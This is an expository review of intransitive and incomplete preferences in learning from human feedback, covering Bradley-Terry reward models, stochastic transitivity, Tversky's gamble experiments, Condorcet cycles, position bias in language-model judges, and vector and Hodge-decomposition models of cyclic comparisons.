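# Intransitive preferences and partial rankings in learning from human feedback

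## Pairwise comparisons, scalar rewards and transitivity

Methods for learning from human feedback train an AI system on people's judgements of its output, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good output. For language models, these judgements are usually comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The annotator may be a person or another language model standing in for one. Developers fit a model to many such choices and then train the language model against it. The standard methods assign each response a single number, its reward, which places all the responses in a single ranking from best to worst. Real comparisons do not always fit such a ranking. They can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, or leave a pair of responses with no order at all.

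### From comparisons to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to modern neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, fitted a reward function to the contractors' choices, and trained the system to collect as much predicted reward as possible. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment was enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes three steps for language models. First, developers train a language model that can follow instructions. Next, they collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. The reward model is normally another language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Finally, they sample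 responses from the first model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of response A to a given prompt. Then

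P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Only differences count, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives one derivation of the formula, in which an annotator perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side), the resulting choice probabilities are exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities.

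Training the reward model means finding the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. For a comparison in which the annotator preferred response w to response l, the loss is

−log σ(r(w) − r(l)),

and the training procedure minimizes the average of this over the dataset. The loss is close to zero when w already has a much higher reward than l, and large when the rewards point firmly the wrong way.

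What remains is to turn rewards into a training signal for the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The usual objective, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, set out before proposing their own, is to maximize

(average reward of the policy's responses) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from the model that training began with, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Zeng and colleagues give a closed form for the best policy in the idealized case where one can list every possible response. Each response's probability is its reference probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their original relative odds. Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons,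 without a separate reward model, but this does not remove the assumption. Direct preference optimization, a widely used method of this kind, still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, with the reward implicit in the policy.

It helps to have a quantity that makes sense whether or not rewards exist. The preference score of A against B is the log-odds that A wins:

s(A, B) = log [ P(A beats B) / (1 − P(A beats B)) ].

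The score s(A, B) is zero when A has a 50% chance of beating B and about 0.85 when that chance is 70%. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two responses changes its sign but not its size. This form can represent any table of pair probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Bradley-Terry is the special case s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B). A preference model, in the broad sense, is any trained model that gives the probability that one response beats another, whether or not it uses a scalar reward.

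### What transitivity requires

A reward function can represent someone's preferences only if they are complete and transitive, two conditions that Zeng and colleagues list separately. Preferences are complete if every pair has an order, and transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. Preferences that violate transitivity are called intransitive, and a closed chain such as A over B, B over C, C over A is a preference cycle.

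Annotators disagree with one another and with themselves, so in practice transitivity has to be defined in terms of probabilities. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, give the usual definitions. Suppose that A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the probability that A beats C to be at least the larger of the other two probabilities, and moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller. Weak stochastic transitivity is the weakest condition that guarantees an overall ranking, possibly with ties, that agrees with every majority.

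Bradley-Terry goes beyond all of these. Add up the preference scores around a loop and every reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

s(A, B) + s(B, C) + s(C, A) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

Scores cancel in the same way around a loop of any length. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) describes this condition as a walk in which any score gained must be lost before returning to the start. The converse also holds when every pair of responses has a score. If the scores around every triangle sum to zero, then setting r(A) = 0 for one response A and r(X) = s(X, A) for every other response X gives rewards that reproduce all the scores. Equivalently, "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" must be as probable as "A beats C, C beats B, B beats A". *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton,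 Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this version to the 1950s and 1960s.

Two of the probabilities in a triangle thus fix the third, a property that *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) calls linear transitivity. Say that A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The scores add, the odds multiply, and Bradley-Terry permits only one value for A against C, namely 84.5%. Other values are perfectly possible in real data:

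| A beats C | Sum of scores around the loop | What holds |
|---|---|---|
| 84.5% | 0 | Bradley-Terry |
| 75% | 0.60 | Strong transitivity, but not Bradley-Terry |
| 60% | 1.29 | Weak transitivity only |
| 40% | 2.10 | None: the majorities form a cycle |

A statistical test can decisively reject the Bradley-Terry model on a dataset that contains no cycle, so a poor fit does not by itself show that preferences are intransitive. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how restrictive the model is by counting parameters. A table of pair probabilities for n responses has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, while Bradley-Terry has n − 1 free parameters. For ten responses, that is 45 free entries compared with 9 parameters.

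### The smallest failure

In a balanced cycle of three responses, annotators might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. If they compare each pair 100 times, A wins 80 times against B and 20 times against C, for a total of 100 wins in 200 comparisons. B and C also win 100 of their 200 comparisons each.

At the best Bradley-Terry fit, the model predicts as many wins for each item as it actually had, a property Hamilton and colleagues discuss as the retrodictive criterion. Equal rewards satisfy it because they predict exactly 100 wins for each response. Once we fix the arbitrary constant, the log-likelihood is strictly concave, so this solution is unique. The fitted model gives 50% for all three pairs, and its average loss is log 2, or about 0.693, the same as for a coin toss. The fit is the same even if the annotators are unanimous and every 80% becomes 100%. Training on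 equal rewards leaves the language model's relative odds of producing A, B and C unchanged, even though the 300 comparisons had a clear majority on every pair.

A real reward model is a neural network fitted to many prompts at once, and it will rarely give three responses exactly equal rewards, instead ranking them in a strict order. Matching all three majorities would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible, so the model can match at most two of the three, or 66.7%. Of the six possible orders, three match two majorities and the other three match only one. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on four datasets that they had built to contain such cycles, and accuracy was 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. The researchers liken this to random guessing, though three of the four figures are closer to the two-thirds ceiling than to 50%.

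A lopsided cycle can lead to worse predictions than a balanced one. Suppose that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, again with 100 comparisons per pair. The win totals are 130 for A, 100 for C and 70 for B. The fitted rewards are in the same order as the totals, so the model predicts that A beats C about 60% of the time and that C beats B about 60% of the time. Annotators preferred the other option in both cases. The model correctly predicts that A usually beats B, but its probability of 70% is far below the observed 90%.

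Whether that is a mistake depends on what the ranking is for, because A does have the best overall record. Ordering items by their average chance of winning is an old voting rule called the Borda count. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that Bradley-Terry training also yields this order when preferences depend on context the learner cannot see, provided that pairs are sampled uniformly. In that paper's experiments, the sampling was uneven, with most candidates coming from the model's own predictions, and the order differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. So when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, the ranking depends partly on which pairs are compared.

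### Pairs without an order

A complete ranking orders every pair of responses. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to complete rankings of more than two responses. A partial ranking leaves some pairs unordered, which can happen because the annotator judged the two responses equal (a tie), because no annotator was asked to compare them (a missing comparison), or because an annotator was asked but could not reach a verdict (incomparability).

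This distinction dates from the start of the method. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. They recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the incomparable pairs.

Under the loss above, counting a tie as half a vote for each response has the same influence on the rewards as two half-weight comparisons with opposite winners. The reward model therefore cannot distinguish two responses of equal quality from two that split the annotators evenly. A prediction of 50% could result from either case or from a balanced cycle.

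Missing comparisons are unavoidable because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. Bradley-Terry fills them in by addition. It adds the reward difference between A and B to that between B and C, which gives the difference between A and C. Fang and colleagues note that the comparisons must at least form a connected network, because otherwise the rewards in one group of responses cannot be related to those in another. Inferring comparisons this way is only as reliable as the assumption that preferences are transitive, and missing comparisons also make that assumption harder to check. If nobody compared A with C, a cycle among the three responses cannot be detected. Jiang and colleagues give a larger example in which every triangle of compared items is consistent but a loop of six is not, which could not happen if every pair had been compared.

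Incomparability is easy to confuse with a tie. Suppose that a prompt asks for a message of condolence, that response A is a poem and response B a plain letter, and that the annotator cannot say which is better. Fixing a clumsy line in the poem gives A′, which is plainly better than A. If A and B were exactly equal, A′ would have to beat B. But an annotator who could not choose between A and B may well be unable to choose between A′ and B. If the developers record both of these comparisons as ties, the data will show A equal to B, B equal to A′, and A′ better than A. The scores around this loop do not sum to zero, and the triple violates even weak stochastic transitivity. The intransitivity comes from how the comparisons were recorded, since the annotator has no circular preferences.

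Apart from such bookkeeping accidents, cycles and gaps are different failures of one complete ranking. A cycle violates transitivity even when every pair has a clear answer, while a gap violates completeness even though the existing answers may be transitive, so a remedy for one need not fix the other. A preference embedding model, which computes its scores from a vector for each response, can represent a cycle, but it still returns a probability for every pair, including pairs that no annotator could judge. The classical statistical models for ties add a third outcome to each comparison, but they still use a difference of scalar rewards. Fang and colleagues list strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles, among the properties of all such models.

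## Why preferences form cycles: single people, groups and language-model judges

A preference cycle in a set of comparisons may come from one annotator whose preferences are circular, from several annotators whose rankings are each consistent but differ from one another, or from noise. All three can produce the same recorded comparisons. Psychologists have disagreed about the single-person case since the 1960s, and many of their arguments also apply to language-model judges.

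### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence that one person can have circular preferences comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He lists seven earlier experiments that looked for violations of weak stochastic transitivity, none of which found a significant one. Tversky wanted to find out whether he could produce cycles reliably, not how common they are.

His method relied on people who care most about one attribute but ignore small differences in it. Suppose that an annotator sees three responses with these qualities:

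| Response | Accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| y1 | 2 | 6 |
| y2 | 3 | 4 |
| y3 | 4 | 2 |

The annotator puts accuracy first, but ignores a gap of one point and picks the more readable response instead. So y1 beats y2, and y2 beats y3, but y3 beats y1 because it is two points more accurate. Tversky calls this rule a lexicographic semiorder, and the numbers come from his example of an employer choosing between job applicants. The rule is reasonable for anyone who can only judge accuracy roughly, but it can produce a cycle because gaps that are each small enough to ignore can add up to one that is large enough to count.

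He used five gambles in the experiment. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. From each gamble to the next, the probability rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents, so the last, gamble e, paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Expected value rose steadily from $1.46 to $1.83. The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win.

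Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates. He kept the eight who usually took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but chose e over a. Over five weekly sessions, they judged each of the ten pairs 20 times. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and by Tversky's test the violation was significant for five. One participant chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%. Under Bradley-Terry, those four figures imply that the participant would choose a over e more than 99% of the time, but the participant did so in only 15% of trials. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

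In a second experiment, students chose between hypothetical college applicants. Tversky selected 15 of the 36 students and built a set of applicants around each student's apparent threshold. About 31% of the triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% he would have expected from noisy but transitive choosers.

Tversky designed the options to produce cycles and picked the people most likely to show them, so none of these figures is a base rate. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Among 36 new students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he widened the gaps in probability.

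Cycles can also arise without a threshold rule. Suppose a person compares two options attribute by attribute, converts each difference into an advantage using an increasing function for that attribute, and adds up the advantages. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this procedure is transitive only if every function is linear. Giving small differences less than proportional weight is therefore enough to create a cycle among some options. A person who gives each option an overall value and compares those values can never produce a cycle. A reward model also scores each response separately, but annotators usually see two responses together, which encourages them to compare attribute by attribute.

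### Circular preferences or changing ones?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that a person can have a transitive ranking at every moment and still violate weak stochastic transitivity. In their example, an academic adviser meets a student three times a week and always picks whichever of two places is closer to the classroom where she has just taught. She ranks the places A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Over a term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, so the student sees a cycle even though she always ranks the places by distance.

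This explanation has a limit, which makes it testable. A single strict ranking can agree with at most two of the three links in a cycle. So however a person moves between rankings,

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2.

This is one form of what is known as the triangle inequality. For three options, Regenwetter and colleagues' test comes down to checking it in both directions around the loop, and it can disagree with a test for majority cycles either way:

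| A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Do the majorities form a cycle? | Could changing rankings explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 2.1 | No | No |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 2.4 | Yes | No |

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to 107 sets of group data from earlier studies. Twelve exceeded the limit, but only four did so significantly, which is no more than chance would produce. They put little weight on this result because some of the studies let participants go back and change their answers. For the participant quoted above, the largest sum in any triple is 2.15, which is over the limit, but with 20 trials per pair the excess is smaller than one standard error.

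Tversky's statistics were also flawed. He compared his results with a chi-square distribution, which is the wrong reference when the hypothesis consists of inequalities and the data violate them. Regenwetter and colleagues report that Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one of the violations was still significant. Few people seem to have noticed the correction, as Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still cited Tversky as having shown violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

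One answer to this objection is a 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson, which favoured Tversky's conclusion over the other models they considered. Regenwetter and colleagues reply that those models did not include a person who moves between rankings. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had already questioned the triangle inequality for a different reason, which is that it works on overall proportions. If half of a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half has the opposite preferences, every pair splits 50–50. The group then passes both tests even though none of its members has transitive preferences.

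Birnbaum and Gutierrez therefore checked whether each person's full pattern of choices recurred when the person judged the same pairs again. They ran Tversky's gambles with hundreds of participants, and very few repeated an intransitive pattern. The number was slightly higher, but still small, when the display showed probabilities as pictures without numbers. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, used the same approach on other gambles and could retain the hypothesis that every participant was transitive. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, were still comparing rival accounts of such violations. But stable circular preferences in one person seem rare, even with gambles designed to produce them. Long texts differ in many more ways than gambles do, which gives Tversky's mechanism more chances to operate,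 but whether annotators use it when judging such texts is an open question.

### Annotators who each have a ranking

Circular majorities are much easier to get from a group. Take three annotators, each with a complete and transitive ranking of the same three responses:

| Annotator's ranking | y1 or y2? | y2 or y3? | y3 or y1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1, y2, y3 | y1 | y2 | y1 |
| y2, y3, y1 | y2 | y2 | y3 |
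| y3, y1, y2 | y1 | y3 | y3 |
| **Pooled** | **y1, 2/3** | **y2, 2/3** | **y3, 2/3** |

This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The adviser's week has the same structure, with days in place of people. As with any balanced cycle, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. But a developer who knew which annotator made each comparison could fit one reward function per annotator and predict every comparison correctly.

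If three annotators each ranked three responses at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. Real annotators agree more than they would by chance, which makes cycles less likely. If more than half of a group holds the same strict ranking, the majority choice in every pair follows that ranking, so no cycle is possible.

The one human dataset that Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) analysed in this way, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, seems close to that situation. It comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. They fitted a model with several rankings, which gave 59% of the weight to a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, 26% to one that protects doctors and executives, and 15% to a third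 that resembled neither. A single ranking therefore misrepresents a large minority. A majority cycle, however, would need at least one pair on which the largest group's support for its own ranking fell below about 85%. Above that level, the group's 59% weight gives its ranking a majority on the pair whatever the other groups prefer.

The triangle inequality also limits how strong a cycle a group of transitive annotators can produce. Suppose 80% of annotators support each link in a cycle of three. The average annotator then agrees with 2.4 links. A transitive annotator can agree with at most two, and a circular one agrees with all three, so at least 40% of the annotators must be circular. This only holds if the same mix of people judges every pair. If one team compares A with B, a second compares B with C and a third compares C with A, the data could contain a unanimous cycle even though every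 annotator is transitive.

None of these studies asked people to compare language-model responses, so none measures how often cycles occur in the human comparisons that developers train on. The cyclic datasets of Zhang and colleagues do not measure this either, because the researchers assembled the cycles themselves from UltraFeedback, a public collection of model-written ratings. Many datasets cannot be used to estimate a rate because annotators see only two responses per prompt, and a cycle requires at least three.

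### Language models as judges

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often model judges give intransitive verdicts. They tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares other models' responses to the same instructions. They ran the judge on every pair of responses twice in each order and averaged the resulting probabilities. They then checked for intransitive verdicts in four sets of three models, chosen so that the models were either close together or far apart in quality.

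The rates depend heavily on how one treats near-ties. Xu and colleagues counted any averaged probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and counted a triple as non-transitive if its wins, losses and ties did not fit any ranking. They also repeated the count without the tie band, and in that count almost every non-transitive triple is a true cycle.

| Quality gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with near-ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with near-ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
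|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large, small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small, large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Small, small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The figures without the tie band are the better guide to cycles. If a judge prefers A to B with probability 53% and B to C with probability 49%, Bradley-Terry puts A's chance against C at about 52%. With the tie band, these become a win for A over B and ties for the other two pairs, which counts as non-transitive even though the probabilities fit a scalar reward perfectly. Judges with many verdicts near 50%, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo in this setup, will therefore score badly whether or not they have any cycles. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce true cycles in 25% of triples, while both of these judges stayed under 3%.

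Most of what remains appears to involve position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. In the extreme case, a judge that always picks the response shown first will choose A from the pair (A, B), B from (B, C) and C from (C, A), which forms a cycle even though the judge has no preference among the three. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results gives every response a 50% win rate, which removes the cycle.

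For the three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdicts in both orders on 217 of roughly 800 instructions, and only one of those 217 was non-transitive. The remaining instructions, where the order changed at least one verdict, included 67 non-transitive cases with the tie band and 22 without it. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one. They suggest that the judge's criteria may also be circular when responses are close in quality, though one case in 217 is weak evidence for this.

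In their experiments with prompts, asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering reduced position bias, and the number of order-consistent instructions rose from 217 to 301. But the number of cycles without the tie band also rose, from 23 to 47. So reducing position bias does not automatically reduce cycles, even though 46 of the 47 cycles were on instructions where the order of presentation still mattered.

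Averaging over many instructions also hides cycles. Xu and colleagues found no cycle when they compared 20 models by overall win rate, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. A cycle appeared when they called the judge only once per comparison, with the two responses in random order: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. In the first, more careful setup, the departures from Bradley-Terry were small. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

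In an earlier study, *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) judged models of the same period more harshly. They had five models compare the answer options to 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions two at a time, in both orders. The models chose the same option in both orders between 67% and 83% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Transitivity scores ranged from 89% to 97%, compared with about 59% by chance. GPT-4o scored lowest on both measures, although it put the correct answer first most often.

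Zhao and colleagues describe this as poor transitivity, but high and low scores are both hard to interpret. They calculated transitivity separately for each order of presentation, always keeping the options in the same sequence. A judge that always picked the first option would therefore get a perfect score, since its choices would reproduce the sequence. The questions also have correct answers, so a cycle here reflects gaps in knowledge more than preferences. The study's order-consistency scores are more informative.

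*ELSPR* (2025) presents a method for removing non-transitive verdicts from the data used to train judges. This makes sense if the cycles are errors, but it discards information if they reflect several rankings at once.

### Several rankings inside one model

Chawla and colleagues argue for that second reading. They had seven open-weight models choose between pairs of items in four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, whom to sacrifice in a Moral Machine dilemma, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items. They presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt, and collected several answers in each condition.

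They first tested whether a single scale of values could explain the answers. They measured how far, on average, triples of items fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared this with the shortfall they would expect if each probability depended only on the gap between two items' average win rates, plus sampling noise. With both the wording and the order fixed, the shortfall was significantly larger than expected for every model on every task. This is good evidence that position bias and varied prompts don't fully explain the shortfall. The excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

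The test rules out a single scale on which the same gap between two options always produces the same choice probability. The researchers go further and conclude that no single ordering can account for the choices, but strong stochastic transitivity can fail while a single ranking still agrees with every majority. Some of the violations are real cycles, though. In the Moral Machine task, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

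To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. For each comparison, the mixture first draws one set of rewards, with probability π_k for set k, and then decides the winner from that set:

P(A beats B) = Σ_k π_k [ α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B)) ].

Here α_k is the probability of a coin toss instead of a real choice. The researchers tested the fitted models on held-out pairs of items. The mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine and little or no gain on jokes and city populations.

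The meaning of the extra rankings depends on the task. On city populations, one of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings put Denver 41st among the 50 cities, while two others put it third. This question has a right answer (Denver is the 19th largest city in the country), so the disagreement looks like unstable knowledge. On moral dilemmas, the rankings may correspond to different values, but Chawla and colleagues have no independent check on what they mean. They claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings.

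The mixture cannot be the full explanation either. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking, yet the test had rejected a single scale there too. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives is the clearest of these cases, with one of the largest excesses. Mixtures of this kind also cannot reproduce a balanced cycle at 80%, however many rankings they contain, because every Bradley-Terry model obeys the triangle inequality and so does any weighted average of such models.

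### Telling a cycle from noise

A single pass through three pairs is weak evidence of whether an annotator's preferences are cyclic. Suppose an annotator truly prefers A to B and B to C, but answers each comparison wrongly 20% of the time. If the other two answers are correct, one mistake on A against C is enough to create a cycle. Overall, 16% of this annotator's passes will look cyclic.

Repeating the comparisons helps in two ways. Birnbaum and Gutierrez use the first repeat to estimate the error rate. If an annotator errs on a given pair with probability e, independently each time, then the two answers will differ with probability

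2e(1 − e),

whichever response the annotator really prefers. If 32% of answers change on the second showing, the error rate is 20%. The estimate does not assume that preferences are transitive, so it cannot explain cycles away by construction.

The other benefit is that slips rarely repeat themselves in the same pattern:

| Annotator | Cycle in one pass | Same cycle in two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin every time | 25% | 3.1% |
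| Transitive, 20% errors | 16% | 1.7% |
| Circular, 20% errors | 52% | 26% |

After one pass, the circular annotator is about three times as likely as the transitive one to show a cycle. After two, it is about fifteen times as likely to have shown the same cycle both times. This comparison requires the same annotator to judge all three pairs at least twice each, with other comparisons in between so that the annotator does not just repeat remembered answers. Swapping the positions of the responses between passes keeps position bias from being mistaken for a stable preference.

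Repeating the choices cannot always distinguish a circular preference from a changing ranking. An adviser whose ranking changed at random before every choice would produce the same data as a person with a circular preference and an error rate of one-third. Telling them apart would require outside information about what drives the changes, such as the adviser's teaching timetable. The triangle inequality rules out changing rankings only when the choice probabilities around the cycle average more than two-thirds.

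Weak cycles also take a lot of data to detect. With 20 repeats of a pair, a response must win at least 15 times to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. If an annotator truly prefers one response two-thirds of the time, that response has about a 30% chance of reaching 15 wins. If the answers are independent, the chance that all three preferences in the cycle pass is under 3%. Few people would read the same three responses often enough to improve these odds.

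Language-model judges can repeat the same comparison many times cheaply, but the prompt should vary between repeats. A judge running at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output, will give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time. That agreement shows only that the computation is stable. Changing the order of the responses or the wording of the instructions makes the repeats more useful. A cycle that survives those changes is much harder to attribute to the way the question was asked.

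## Vector models of cyclic games before their use on language models

Researchers who rate game players dealt with cycles well before developers of language models did. Ratings in chess, Go and many video games usually come from the Elo system, which is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. After each match, the system moves points from the loser to the winner, with a larger transfer when the result was unexpected. Rock, paper and scissors form a balanced cycle, so they all end up with the same rating.

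*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that replacing each player's rating with a list of skills is not enough to represent cycles. If the model takes a weighted sum of A's skills and subtracts the same weighted sum for B, each player is still reduced to a single number, as in Bradley-Terry. To represent cycles, the model has to let a skill count for more against some opponents than against others.

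### Blades and chests

The blade-chest model of Chen and Joachims (2016) gives each player two vectors. The blade represents the player's attack, and the chest represents the place where an attack would hurt it. With s(A, B) now standing for the log-odds that player A beats player B, one version of the model is

s(A, B) = ‖blade_B − chest_A‖² − ‖blade_A − chest_B‖² + r(A) − r(B).

A does well against B when A's blade is close to B's chest and B's blade is far from A's chest. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* explains that two dimensions are enough for rock-paper-scissors. The three chests can sit at the corners of a triangle, with each player's blade on the chest of the player it beats. If the triangle is equilateral and the ratings are equal, every winner's score is the square of the side length. A side of about 1.18 reproduces the balanced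 80% cycle, for which Bradley-Terry could only predict 50% for each pair.

The other version uses inner products:

s(A, B) = blade_A · chest_B − blade_B · chest_A + r(A) − r(B).

Expanding the squares in the distance version gives twice the blade and chest terms of this one, plus a number for A minus a number for B. Those numbers act as extra ratings, so the two versions otherwise differ only in scale. Both reduce to Bradley-Terry when all the vectors are zero.

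Chen and Joachims tested the model on online video games, sports, peer grading and elections. They found the clearest intransitivity in the video games, where the vectors predicted results better than a single rating could. But *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) notes that the good results required many dimensions, roughly in proportion to the number of players, so the number of parameters grows as fast as the number of pairs. The loss is also non-convex, so training can settle on a poor solution, and there was little theory for choosing the dimension.

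### Row averages and the remainder

Balduzzi and colleagues start from the full table of scores and split it in two, using the combinatorial Hodge theory of Jiang and colleagues. The reward of each of the n players is the average of its row, with its score against itself counted as zero:

r(A) = (1/n) Σ_X s(A, X).

The differences r(A) − r(B) form the transitive component. Whatever they fail to explain is the cyclic component:

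c(A, B) = s(A, B) − [r(A) − r(B)].

Every score appears in the table once with a plus and once with a minus, so the rewards sum to zero. Each row of c therefore also sums to zero, so no player is better than any other on average in the cyclic component. This also makes the two components orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries sum to zero. No other choice of rewards gives a cyclic component with a smaller sum of squares. The squares of the two components add up to the squares of the original scores, so one can state what share of a table is cyclic.

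Substituting the definition of r gives another reading of the remainder:

c(A, B) = (1/n) Σ_X [s(A, B) + s(B, X) + s(X, A)].

The cyclic component for A and B is the average of the sums around the loops that pass through both. Bradley-Terry requires every loop sum to be zero, so the cyclic component is zero for every pair exactly when Bradley-Terry holds.

Take three players with scores of 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 1 for A over C:

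| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1. These give predicted scores of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 2 for A over C. Subtracting these from the real scores leaves 1, 1 and −1, which is a cycle of strength 1 because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 1. The squared scores sum to 9, of which the transitive component accounts for 6 and the cyclic component for 3.

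The cyclic component makes up a third of this table, but the table contains no preference cycle. A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and A beats C 73% of the time. Majority preferences form a cycle only if the cyclic component is large enough to reverse a difference in rewards.

With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley-Terry training would arrive at the same three rewards here. It would predict 73% for the two pairs whose true rate is 88%, and 88% for the pair whose true rate is 73%. The rewards agree because the example is symmetric. They can differ in other cases because row averages are means of log-odds, while Bradley-Terry training matches win totals. In the earlier lopsided cycle of 90%, 60% and 60%, row averages put A about 0.60 above C, while the Bradley-Terry fit puts A about 0.42 above C.

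The split also depends on which other agents are in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues describe three agents in a cycle, each beating the next 90% of the time, and all with an Elo rating of zero. Adding a second copy of C, which loses to B and beats A, raises B to 63 and lowers A to −63, although neither agent has changed. A set of responses with several near-copies would distort rewards in the same way. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) cites a finding that ratings may also never settle when the current ratings decide who plays whom.

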